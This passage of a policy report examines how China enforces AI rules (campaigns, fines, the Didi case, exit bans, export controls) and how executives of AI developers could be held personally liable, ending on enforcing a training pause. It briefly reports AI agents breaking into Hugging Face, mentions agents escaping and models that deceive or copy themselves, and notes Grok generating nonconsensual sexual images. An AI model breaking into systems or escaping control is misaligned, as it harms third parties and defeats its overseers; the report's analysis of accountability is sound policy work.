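Much of the enforcement happens in campaigns. In April 2026 the CAC launched a four-month campaign against disinformation and other harmful AI content, which also checked whether models had been filed and had proper safety reviews, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reports that in the first phase officials took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products. They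 also penalised 26,000 accounts and took down nine open-source datasets. Huawei added a check for filing and labels to its app store.

The second phase concentrated on false information, violent content, impersonation and harm to children. The OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps were removed or penalised. The CAC treated big developers more gently. It urged the companies behind Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie, four of the leading chatbots, to inspect themselves and get better at blocking content harmful to minors, according to Yangchengpai's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026).

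Other campaigns had similar targets. TechNode (2026) reported in February that 13,421 accounts had been penalised for posting unlabelled or misleading AI content. Shanghai's regulator had about 2,700 AI agents taken down in spring 2025, according to TechNode (2025). These totals show that Chinese regulators can act on a very large scale. They are little evidence of whether violations became rarer, and rules about posts are much simpler to enforce than rules about safety testing.

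### Fines for companies and individuals

The 2023 measures set no fines of their own. A draft proposed fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), but the final version refers to the penalties in other laws. Where those laws set none, it allows only warnings, public criticism, orders to correct a problem and suspension of the service. The most important of the other laws is the Cybersecurity Law, whose latest amendments took effect on 1 January 2026.

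| Law | Highest fine for a company | Highest fine for a responsible individual |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended | 10 million yuan | 1 million yuan |
| Data Security Law, for illegally sending important data abroad | 10 million yuan | 1 million yuan |
| Personal Information Protection Law | 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover | 1 million yuan |

Under the amended Cybersecurity Law, officials can fine a company up to 2 million yuan for failing to stop banned content from spreading if the case is serious, and up to 10 million if the consequences are especially serious. The old maximum was 500,000. Officials can also fine managers and other people directly responsible, from 200,000 to 1 million yuan in the worst cases. The amendment confirms that they can reduce or waive a penalty for a company that promptly repairs the damage, which gives it some reason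 to come forward.

A fine of 10 million yuan is about $1.4 million, close to the maximum for one violation of California's SB 53. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, had revenue of 996 billion yuan in the year to March 2025, so it took in that much about every five minutes. For large developers, the orders that accompany a fine matter far more, since the authorities can close an app or revoke a business licence. The Personal Information Protection Law also lets them ban managers from senior posts for a time. Under criminal law, refusing an order to fix security failings can lead to up to three years in prison if the consequences are serious.

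### Didi

The case against Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, shows how the CAC can combine these sanctions. Didi listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021, reportedly after regulators had urged it to wait. Two days later the CAC opened a security review and stopped Didi from registering new users. On 4 July it ordered app stores to remove the main app, and officials from seven government departments later moved into the company's offices.

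In July 2022 the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, for illegally collecting and using personal data. That was 4.6 percent of the company's 2021 revenue, close to the legal maximum. The CAC also fined the chief executive, Cheng Wei, and the president, Jean Liu, 1 million yuan each. Didi could not resume registering new users until January 2023.

The order came a year before the fine, so Didi lost customers to its rivals before it was formally found guilty. By the time it left the New York exchange in June 2022, its shares had fallen more than 80 percent from their listing price, though shares in other Chinese technology companies had also fallen steeply. The two executives' fines of 1 million yuan each were small next to those losses, and being named in the decision may have mattered more to them.

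The long inspection inside Didi is the one valuable feature of the case as a model for AI safety, because a regulator would need much the same access to prove that a developer had skipped a test. But the CAC acted only after Didi had listed abroad, though it said some of the violations went back to June 2015. The timing suggests that political anger, rather than routine supervision, prompted the case.

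### Summonses, chips and seats on the board

The authorities often summon a company, tell it what is wrong and expect it to comply, without needing a formal penalty. In September 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models by secretly passing their own customers' requests to Claude. The CAC summoned all seven and then investigated DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026).

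The CAC's concern was different from Anthropic's. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports that officials were investigating whether sensitive data from Chinese users had reached an American company. The investigation did not focus on Alibaba, which accounted for about four fifths of the 190 million exchanges that Anthropic counted. As of 22 September, the CAC had questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot but had not decided on any penalty. Despite its wide powers of inspection, the CAC apparently learned of the problem from a report by a foreign competitor of these companies.

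Officials also influence which chips developers buy. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The CAC wanted them to use Chinese chips, though many developers preferred Nvidia's. The state was therefore willing to disadvantage its AI companies, at least for the sake of self-reliance.

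The Communist Party and the state have some influence inside companies as well. Chinese law requires companies to support the activities of party organisations among their staff. In 2021, a state-backed fund bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Such a director could pass on warnings that never reach the public. However, the stake concerned ByteDance's news and video business, and a seat on a subsidiary's board doesn't mean anyone in government reads its model test results.

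### Exit bans

China has used exit bans, which stop people from leaving the country, against the founders of an AI company. Manus, which makes AI agents, had moved from China to Singapore, and Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion in December 2025. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned the co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing and questioned them about foreign investment rules. Officials then told them they could not leave, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). A foreign ministry spokesman said he was unaware of the matter, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026).

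China blocked the sale to Meta in April. Fortune (2026) notes that Beijing routinely bars people who may face investigation from leaving the country. By August, Manus had announced that it would operate independently again, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026). Now Finance's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令* relays a later Financial Times report that China planned to lift the travel ban and that Xiao had told staff he would soon return to Singapore. It is unclear whether both founders have since left China.

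The exit ban gave Beijing leverage over a company that had moved its headquarters abroad, but it worked only because the founders went to China when summoned. Another founder in Singapore might now refuse to go.

The reported limits on DeepSeek's staff are broader and less certain. The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, leading AI specialists at private companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have needed permission for foreign trips since early 2026. By late September, the requirement also covered the spouses and children of some executives, according to InternetUA's summary of Bloomberg's report, *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Officials reportedly planned to add more people. Requiring permission is milder than a ban, and no public report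 shows how often officials refuse it.

Under exit rules that took effect on 15 September 2026, China can stop citizens from leaving the country if it decides that they endanger "industrial or technological security" or if they break technology import and export rules, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, warns in the article that officials can define such offences vaguely and adjust them easily.

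These restrictions keep expertise and technology in China, and none of them seems intended to improve safety. They could make safety worse if researchers stopped meeting foreign colleagues who work on the same dangers.

### Draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that a company would need a licence to deploy a restricted model overseas. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models remotely through websites, apps and programming interfaces, whereas the US Commerce Department tried to control remote access when it ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5.

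Technology already published in papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through a simpler procedure. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the ministry adopts a final list, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

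The final list could greatly strengthen the exit rules. An engineer who took a restricted technique to a foreign employer could be breaking the export rules, and that alone could justify an exit ban. The government would also learn more from the registrations about what developers have built, perhaps including models they have not offered to the public in China.

### Could China halt its developers overnight?

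The common claim that Beijing could stop Chinese AI development overnight is close to true for public services. The CAC had Didi's app removed from stores four days after the company's listing. During the national university entrance exams in June 2025, the developers of several leading chatbots switched off photo recognition, a popular feature, so that students could not use it to cheat. They all did so for the same few days, despite competing fiercely with one another.

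Taking a chatbot offline leaves the developer free to train its successor. The 2023 measures don't cover models that a company uses only internally, and they don't require it to report a training run. To halt training, Beijing would probably have to instruct companies and data centres directly. It has many ways to enforce such an order, including its control of the electricity grid and of the large telecoms companies that rent out computing power. But China is not known to have ordered any AI developer to stop training a model, so nobody has seen how quickly or completely such an order would work.

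China's ban on Bitcoin mining is a useful comparison because mining, like AI development, uses buildings full of power-hungry computers. China cracked down in 2021, and its measured share of the world's mining fell to about zero that July and August. By September it was back at 22 percent, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which concluded that many miners had gone underground. The centre located miners by their internet addresses, so some may never have stopped and may only have hidden their location for two months.

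A leading AI developer would have more trouble hiding than a Bitcoin miner. It has thousands of employees or at least a famous name, and the biggest training runs need large data centres that are easy to find. But smaller runs can produce strong models. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips, which need only a few megawatts of power, less than many Bitcoin mines use. A determined company could keep training at that scale for some time.

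Several of the best Chinese models are free to download, and companies around the world run their own copies. A sudden order could stop most public AI services in China, and probably most large training runs, within days or weeks, but it would not stop the copies running abroad.

### Catastrophic risk in guidance and promises

The rules that China enforces most actively have little to do with catastrophes. Zou and Zhang, who analysed the 2023 measures, describe them as aimed particularly at the safety and security of information content. The standard behind the security assessment lists 31 risks in five groups:

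- content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state
- discrimination
- commercial violations, such as stealing trade secrets
- violations of other people's rights, including privacy
- unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine

None of the 31 risks specifically concerns biological weapons or a model escaping control. A Chinese developer that skipped its biological weapons test could still pass the assessment if its model gave acceptable answers to the required questions. Some of those questions might touch on weapons through the ban on terrorist content, but the assessment does not measure how much a model could help a novice make a weapon. The 2024 version of the requirements told developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it set no test for any of these.

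Data protection gets more attention. In May 2025 a national cybersecurity centre named 35 apps, including the chatbots Kimi and Zhipu Qingyan, for illegally collecting personal data, according to the OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025).

Chinese officials discuss catastrophic risk in guidance. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which the standards committee and other bodies published in September 2025 under the CAC's direction, covers loss of control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It recommends measures but has no penalties. The amended Cybersecurity Law also commits the state to stronger monitoring of AI risks and better safety supervision, but this provision imposes no duty on developers.

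Company promises fill some of the gap. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses and study the risks of advanced systems. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment found the commitments similar to those of Western companies. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Chinese ones don't set a level of risk at which a company must stop.

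The most detailed Chinese framework comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing. Their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes warning levels and red lines for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, but developers are not required to follow it.

China could fairly easily extend its existing system to cover catastrophic risk. Unlike SB 53, the filing procedure already requires a company to test a model before public release and lets officials repeat the tests. The standards committee could add a test of whether a model helps users make biological weapons, and set a pass mark. Some of this work may have started, since Xinhua, in its account of the 2026 campaign, credited the developer MiniMax with blocking attempts to write computer viruses and phishing software. The system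 would still not cover internal use unless the government also changed the exemption in the 2023 measures.

### Growth, local interests and the courts

A stricter system would conflict with China's wish to catch up with the United States. Under the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the government wants AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent of the population or market by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Officials with such targets to meet have little reason to delay a promising model. The CAC also made concessions in 2023. Besides dropping the fines, it exempted research and internal use, and replaced a requirement that training data be truthful with a duty to take steps to improve its quality.

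In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang describes a cycle in which Chinese regulators leave technology companies alone for years, crack down suddenly when the leadership's priorities change, and relax when the economic damage becomes clear. Didi's case fits this pattern. The pattern is dangerous for AI safety because a developer can take risks during the lenient years, and a crackdown may follow only after an accident.

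Local governments have mixed motives too. Provincial offices handle the first review of a filing and most inspections, while cities compete to attract AI companies. State-owned funds from Beijing, Hangzhou and Zhuhai have invested in Zhipu, for example. An investor may learn more about a company than an inspector would, but it loses money if the company's model stays off the market. The central CAC can overrule a lenient local office if it learns of the problem.

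A lack of expertise may also limit enforcement. The CAC has long policed online content, which helps it judge what a chatbot says about politics, but testing whether a model can plan a cyberattack takes different skills. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutes, studies such risks but has no power to make a company submit a model.

The courts do little to restrain the regulator. A company can request a formal review of a penalty or sue, but the courts answer to the Communist Party, and in 2017 the country's top judge publicly rejected judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea. Didi accepted its fine and thanked the authorities. A regulator that companies don't dare to sue can act faster than the European Commission, whose case against Intel lasted more than a decade. But nobody independent corrects the Chinese regulator's mistakes, and a company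 can't tell whether it is being punished for a real danger or for displeasing an official.

Weak courts can also reduce enforcement. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California could sue even though the federal government had cleared one of the models for release. If China's leaders decided to overlook a similar incident, provincial prosecutors and private plaintiffs would be unlikely to take the developer to court.

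## Fines, bans and prison for executives of AI companies

Chinese officials can fine a manager personally and stop a founder from leaving the country, while American and European laws written for frontier AI punish only the company. Under American and European laws for other industries, bankers, food executives and heads of listed companies can lose pay, be banned from their industry or go to prison for decisions they made at work.

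### Why punish a person as well

In 2020 Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire its equipment had started. A company can't go to prison, so it received a criminal fine of about $3.5 million. Prosecutors charged no executives.

Shareholders pay for a corporate fine, and the person who took the risk may own few of the shares. Suppose a chief executive owns 0.1 percent of a developer and will get a $20 million bonus if its new model comes out before a competitor's. A $1.5 billion fine would cost her about $1.5 million in share value, so an early release can be worth the risk to her even when it is not worth it to the company. Dennis Muilenburg ran Boeing when two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people. He left with about $62 million in pay and pension benefits and later paid $1 million to settle a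 claim that he had misled investors.

Shareholders can discipline an executive through the company, but an employer can take away only a job and some money, as Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell point out in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment Given the Existence of Corporate Liability?* (1993). These penalties may be far smaller than the harm the executive causes, and only the state can threaten prison.

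This argument is weaker for founders, who often own a lot of their company. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly 13 percent of Meta, so he would bear nearly $200 million of a $1.5 billion fine. That is still a small part of his fortune, and prison may be the only sanction that worries a billionaire much.

### Levels of fault and kinds of penalty

Suppose a test finds that a new model gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, and the law forbids releasing a model with that result. The safety team reports the result to the chief executive, but she approves the release anyway because a competitor is about to launch. Whether a prosecutor could convict her depends on the level of fault the law requires.

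| Level of fault | What the prosecutor would have to prove about the chief executive |
|---|---|
| Strict liability | She was responsible for releases, whatever she knew |
| Negligence | A reasonable executive would have stopped this release |
| Recklessness | She knew of a serious risk and took it without a good reason |
| Knowledge | She knew that the model had failed the test |

Some laws also require wilfulness, which usually means she knew the release was illegal. The safety team's report would be strong evidence for any of these. If she never opened it, the prosecutor would probably have to rely on strict liability or negligence. American courts treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it, but she may have left the report unread only because she was busy.

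The mildest penalty is a personal fine. The state can also take back executives' pay, which is called a clawback. Taking back only an executive's $20 million bonus would not deter her without a fine as well, just as a stop order that only cancels a company's gain would not deter the company.

A ban from office stops an executive from repeating the offence in the same position. In 2007 three executives of Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty over the misleading marketing of the painkiller OxyContin and paid $34.5 million between them. The government then excluded them from federal health programmes for 12 years, which made them almost unemployable in the industry. A ban can also cover only some positions. In 2018 Elon Musk settled a fraud case over his posts about Tesla by paying $20 million and giving up the company's chairmanship for three years, but he remained chief executive.

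### Dotterweich and Park

The American rule closest to strict liability for executives comes from food and drug law. Joseph Dotterweich was president of a small Buffalo company that repackaged drugs and shipped some with the wrong label or strength. A jury convicted him even though it could not agree on whether the company was guilty. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four, because he had a "responsible share" in the shipment.

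*United States v. Park* (1975) applied the rule to a much larger business. John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse, wrote to him about them, and found signs of rodents again two months later. Park said he had passed the problem to subordinates he trusted. He was convicted and fined $250, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had not done so.

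*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) notes that a company officer can be guilty without having done the forbidden act or known of it, but has a defence if he or she was powerless to prevent it. If a law like this covered AI, a prosecutor would have to prove that the company released a model that had failed its test and that the chief executive had the authority to stop the release. The chief executive could be guilty even if she had not read the test report.

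The responsible corporate officer doctrine doesn't currently apply to AI, because it requires a statute that makes the underlying violation a crime without proof of intent. Courts are also reluctant to impose long sentences under it. Slabe notes that the Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to regulatory offences with modest penalties. The owner of an Iowa egg business and his son each got three months in prison after their eggs caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010, and the appeals court judges disagreed even about that sentence.

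### Signing for the accounts

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The chief executive and chief financial officer of every listed company must now certify that each quarterly and annual report is accurate and that they have checked the controls that produce the numbers. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the act was wilful. If misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts, both executives can lose a year's bonuses and profits on share sales, even if someone else committed the misconduct.

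An AI law could make the chief executive certify that the company has run every required test and reported the results truthfully. To convict her of false certification, a prosecutor would have to prove that the certificate was false and that she knew it. If she wrote that the model had failed and that she was releasing it anyway, she would not have broken this rule, so the law would need a separate one to prevent the release. Signing the certificate would also make it harder for her to claim later that nobody had told her about the risk.

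Prosecutors failed to convict the first chief executive they charged with false certification under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth. A jury acquitted him on every count in 2005, even though several of his finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to a huge accounting fraud and testified against him.

Sarbanes-Oxley already covers some AI developers. Anthropic is now a listed company, so its executives have to sign certificates for its reports to investors, as their counterparts at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft do. If one of those reports described a failed safety test as passed, and the misstatement mattered to investors, the signed certificate could become evidence of a crime. OpenAI has not listed its shares, so its chief executive signs no such certificates.

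### Named duties in British finance

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators had trouble proving which banker was responsible for what. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, assigns responsibility in advance. Regulators approve each senior manager, and the bank files a statement of what that person is responsible for. When a bank breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the manager responsible for that area if that manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament meant to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but it moved the burden of proof to the regulators before the regime started.

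The sanctions are an unlimited fine, a public reprimand and a ban from working in finance. If an AI law copied the regime, the regulator would have to show that the release broke a rule, that the chief executive's statement made her responsible for releases, and that she had not taken reasonable steps. It would not have to prove that she knew about the breach, and it would only have to meet the civil standard of proof. If she had approved the release after receiving the failed test result, she would find it very hard to argue that she had taken reasonable steps.

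One of the few cases under the regime concerned a technology launch. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system before it was ready, and many could not get into their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that TSB properly checked its supplier's claim to be ready.

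In Britain, a senior manager can also go to prison for up to seven years for a decision that causes a bank to fail, if the manager knew of that risk and acted far below the standard that could reasonably be expected. Nobody appears to have been tried for this crime. A similar crime for AI executives would have a weakness if it required a catastrophe, because prosecutors could act only after the harm was done.

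### Britain's Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act of 2023 makes executives criminally liable mainly for their dealings with the regulator, Ofcom. When Ofcom demands information from an online platform, it can require the company to name a senior manager responsible for the reply. If the company gives false information or destroys documents, that manager commits an offence unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

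A second offence covers some duties to protect children. Ofcom must first find a breach and order the company to fix it. If the company disobeys without a reasonable excuse, an executive who agreed to this or let it happen through neglect can also get up to two years in prison.

Under rules like these, the chief executive would not commit a crime by approving the release. A prosecutor would need to show either that she had ignored an order to withdraw the model, or that after the regulator asked for the test results, the company lied about them or destroyed them and she did not do everything reasonable to stop it. Executives would therefore get a clear warning before they risked prison, but they would face no personal risk for a first dangerous release.

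### What the law already says about AI executives

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would also allow up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation for anyone who wilfully violates an emergency order from the Commerce Secretary, or wilfully directs or induces someone else to do so.

The prosecutor would have to prove that the chief executive knew of the order and deliberately had the company break it. The prosecutor would not have to prove that the model was dangerous, because the bill bars defendants from challenging the validity of a final order during enforcement. Apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. An executive who was sure that a provisional order was mistaken would therefore have to obey it before challenging it in court. The Supreme Court accepted a similar arrangement for wartime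 price controls in *Yakus v. United States* (1944), but those defendants could have challenged the controls in a special court first.

The clause could also apply to an engineer who keeps a forbidden model running. This may be useful, because an employee told to do so could reply that it is a crime.

Export-control law already carries heavier sentences of up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each wilful violation. Commerce threatened prosecution in its June letter to Anthropic, and the company's executives would have been at risk if they had left Fable 5 running for foreign users. They would have had a reasonable defence. Commerce had long said that remote use of software is not an export, and a person who honestly believes an act is legal has usually not broken the law wilfully.

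General criminal law applies to lies and cover-ups. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating an earlier breach. Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, paid the hackers $100,000, had them sign confidentiality agreements and didn't tell the commission. A jury convicted him of obstruction in 2022, and he got three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. An AI company executive who hid from federal investigators that an AI agent had escaped could face the same charge.

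California also has a little-used 1989 law requiring managers who know of a serious concealed danger in a product to report it within 15 days or risk up to three years in prison. But the law only covers dangers that fall under a regulator's authority, and it is doubtful that those of a frontier model do.

The state laws on frontier AI contain nothing similar. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois act penalize the developer. An early version of SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, but legislators replaced this with civil penalties. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine only the provider of a general-purpose model. In all four places, the chief executive who approved release after the failed test could keep her job and her bonus unless she had broken another law.

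### The Paris investigation of X and Grok

French prosecutors have gone further than any others against the head of a frontier developer, Elon Musk of xAI. In January 2025 they began investigating his social network X over possible fraudulent extraction of data through its algorithm (Noude, 2026, *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*). They later expanded the case to include sexual images that xAI's chatbot Grok had made of real people without their consent. Police searched X's Paris office on 3 February 2026.

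French prosecutors summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, but neither appeared. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's French X Office Searched in Prosecutor's Grok, Bias Probe* (2026) reports that prosecutors summoned them because they regarded both as the platform's de facto managers. French law can thus reach someone who runs a company in practice, whatever their title.

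On 6 May the prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges. The prosecutor's office lists nine groups of suspected offences, including complicity in possessing child sexual abuse images, the distribution of AI-generated sexual images of people who had not consented, and the use of Grok to deny crimes against humanity (Parquet de Paris, 2026). The office asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. If Musk ignores another summons, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing him under formal investigation (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026).

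In late August, Johanna Brousse, head of the office's cybercrime section, was still calling for this step in a forthcoming book. By early December, there was no public sign that the judges had taken it. Formal investigation requires serious or consistent evidence that a person may have taken part in an offence, and can end without a trial.

To convict Musk of complicity, prosecutors would have to prove that he knowingly aided the offence. Reuters' *Why French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk’s X* (2026) reports that experts consulted by the prosecutors believed safeguards could have prevented the Grok images. This helps to show that the company could have acted, but it is weak evidence of what Musk himself knew. A written warning from a safety team, like the one in the failed-test example, would be much better evidence.

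Musk can also stay out of the French prosecutors' reach. The US Justice Department reportedly refused to help their investigation (Petrequin, 2026, *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X’s alleged “complicity”*). France could try him in his absence, but a sentence would mostly limit where he can travel.

Brousse had more success with Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, because he flew to France, where police arrested him at Le Bourget airport in August 2024. The case was partly about Telegram's failure to answer official requests. By Telegram's count, it answered ten French requests for user data in the first half of that year and 673 in the last three months. Durov said the company's policy had hardly changed, and some of the increase may have come from police sending more requests. Still, such a large increase so soon after the arrest suggests that the arrest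 made Telegram more cooperative.

### A crime of failing to prevent AI harm

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face prompted Slabe to propose a new offence for companies. An investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that around 700 agents took part in the attack. A person who did what the agents did would have committed several crimes. But an AI system can't be guilty of a crime, and under American law a company's guilt usually depends on a crime by one of its employees.

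The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposes treating the conduct of a company's AI as the company's own. Slabe objects that the company's safeguards would then not affect its guilt, and that a court would still have to infer a guilty state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct.

Slabe instead adapts a 2023 British law on companies that fail to prevent fraud. The prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it, including for internal use. The company would avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions. Putting this burden on the company makes sense because it has the evidence.

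In the failed-test example, the company would have almost no defence if someone used the model to cause serious harm. The chief executive would not be a defendant, although the company's conviction might end her career. Slabe led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences in Australia that cover individuals, with up to 25 years in prison for officers whose negligence causes a death. It is easy to imagine similar offences for AI executives.

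Slabe expects few convictions and hopes mainly to change how companies behave. Slabe writes that a responsible developer "would have little to worry about". That seems too optimistic while experts still disagree about which precautions are reasonable for a frontier model. After an accident, a jury would have to decide which ones were reasonable, and by then almost any precaution the company had not taken would look obvious.

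### Does personal liability change what executives do?

In the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), about 95 percent of the firms surveyed said that the British banking regime had improved individual behaviour. But the authority was asking firms it supervises about its own rules, and it had no comparison group because the regime covered every British bank. The survey is better evidence that managers now know their responsibilities than that banks became safer.

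Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys compared company accounts from before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008). Managers increasingly used accounting judgements to make profits look better until 2002, and did so much less afterwards. But they more often made real business decisions with the same effect, such as cutting research spending to meet a target, which are harder for an auditor to challenge. An AI executive who had to certify test results might likewise choose easier tests instead of lying about the results of hard ones.

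The act also seems to have made companies more cautious. *Sarbanes-Oxley and Corporate Risk-Taking* (2010), by Leonce Bargeron, Kenneth Lehn and Chad Zutter, found that American companies cut investment and held more cash compared with British and Canadian ones. Sarbanes-Oxley changed auditing, boards and internal controls at the same time, so it is unclear from either study how much the threat of prison contributed.

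*For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), by Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran, examines personal liability among nineteenth-century bankers in New England, where new laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors. Bankers who married after the change had less to lose if their bank failed than those who had married before it. Their banks borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s, especially if the wife was rich. These bankers risked money, not prison, and their banks were small enough for managers to know most of the borrowers. Even so, the study is fairly strong evidence that people take fewer risks with a company when they could lose their own property.

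### Objections

Many people contribute to the release of a frontier model, so it may be unfair to blame one of them. AI also makes blame harder to assign, because the law usually holds people responsible for what they can foresee and control. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, which Microsoft helped to fund, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue that autonomous systems remove this basis for responsibility, and that the developer, the companies that adapt a model and its users each know only part of the risk. They cite a review for Britain's financial regulator, which warns that it may become difficult to identify anyone responsible for an AI's decision. This is a serious objection to punishing an executive for something an agent unexpectedly did. It has much less force when an executive approved a release knowing that the model had failed a test. Assigning duties to named executives,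 as in British banking, would show who made that decision.

Executives cannot insure against prison or a ban, but they may not have to pay their own fines. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, lets a company cover an executive's fine if he or she acted in good faith and had no reason to think the conduct was illegal. Insurance often pays for lawyers and settlements. The law can limit such payments. British financial firms cannot pay the fines that the regulator imposes on their staff, and American listed companies cannot reimburse executives for pay they must return after the company corrects its accounts.

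Companies may also let a junior employee take the blame. The only person American prosecutors charged over the 737 MAX was a test pilot, and a jury acquitted him. The judge who sentenced Sullivan asked why Uber's former chief executive, Travis Kalanick, was not in court too. A law that made each developer name a head of safety could create the same problem if that person had no power to stop a release. The Park doctrine avoids this better than most designs because it holds liable whoever had the authority to prevent the violation, usually a top executive.

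The threat of prison gives people a reason to hide evidence or not to create it. A chief executive might ask the safety team to report bad results by phone, or not to run a test that the model would probably fail. This incentive is strongest when prosecutors must prove what the executive knew. Requiring particular tests and record-keeping helps, as does punishing people more heavily for destroying records than for reporting a failure late. Kaplow and Shavell proposed lighter penalties for companies that report themselves, and the same approach could apply to individuals.

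Talented people might refuse jobs that could end in prison. The British government partly accepted this kind of argument in July 2025, when it proposed to simplify the banking regime because the regime was slow and costly for firms. But London's banks still find chief executives, and the leaders of AI companies earn enough to accept some legal risk. Safety staff are the most likely to be put off, because they would take on much of the liability for a small part of the reward. Limiting criminal liability to those who can approve or stop a release would protect them.

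Finally, a government could prosecute an executive for political reasons. Musk said the French case was politically motivated when he denied the first accusations in 2025. Investigating judges now control that case and are independent of the French government, whereas American federal prosecutors ultimately answer to the president. The danger in the United States is not just theoretical, since one court found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The danger is greatest under strict liability, because some violation is nearly always happening at a company with thousands of employees, and a prosecutor could choose which chief executive to charge. Prosecutors would have much less choice if they had to prove that the executive knowingly defied a published order, but they then couldn't convict an executive who approved the release before any official had heard about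 the failed test.

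## How a state could enforce a pause in AI development

A court can punish an executive for defying an order to stop training only if somebody discovers that the training continued. A development pause is therefore harder to enforce than a ban on release, because training is easier to hide. Customers notice a forbidden release almost at once, but training happens in a data centre where the company controls the machines and records. The company could also halt the run during an inspection and later resume it from a saved copy of the model.

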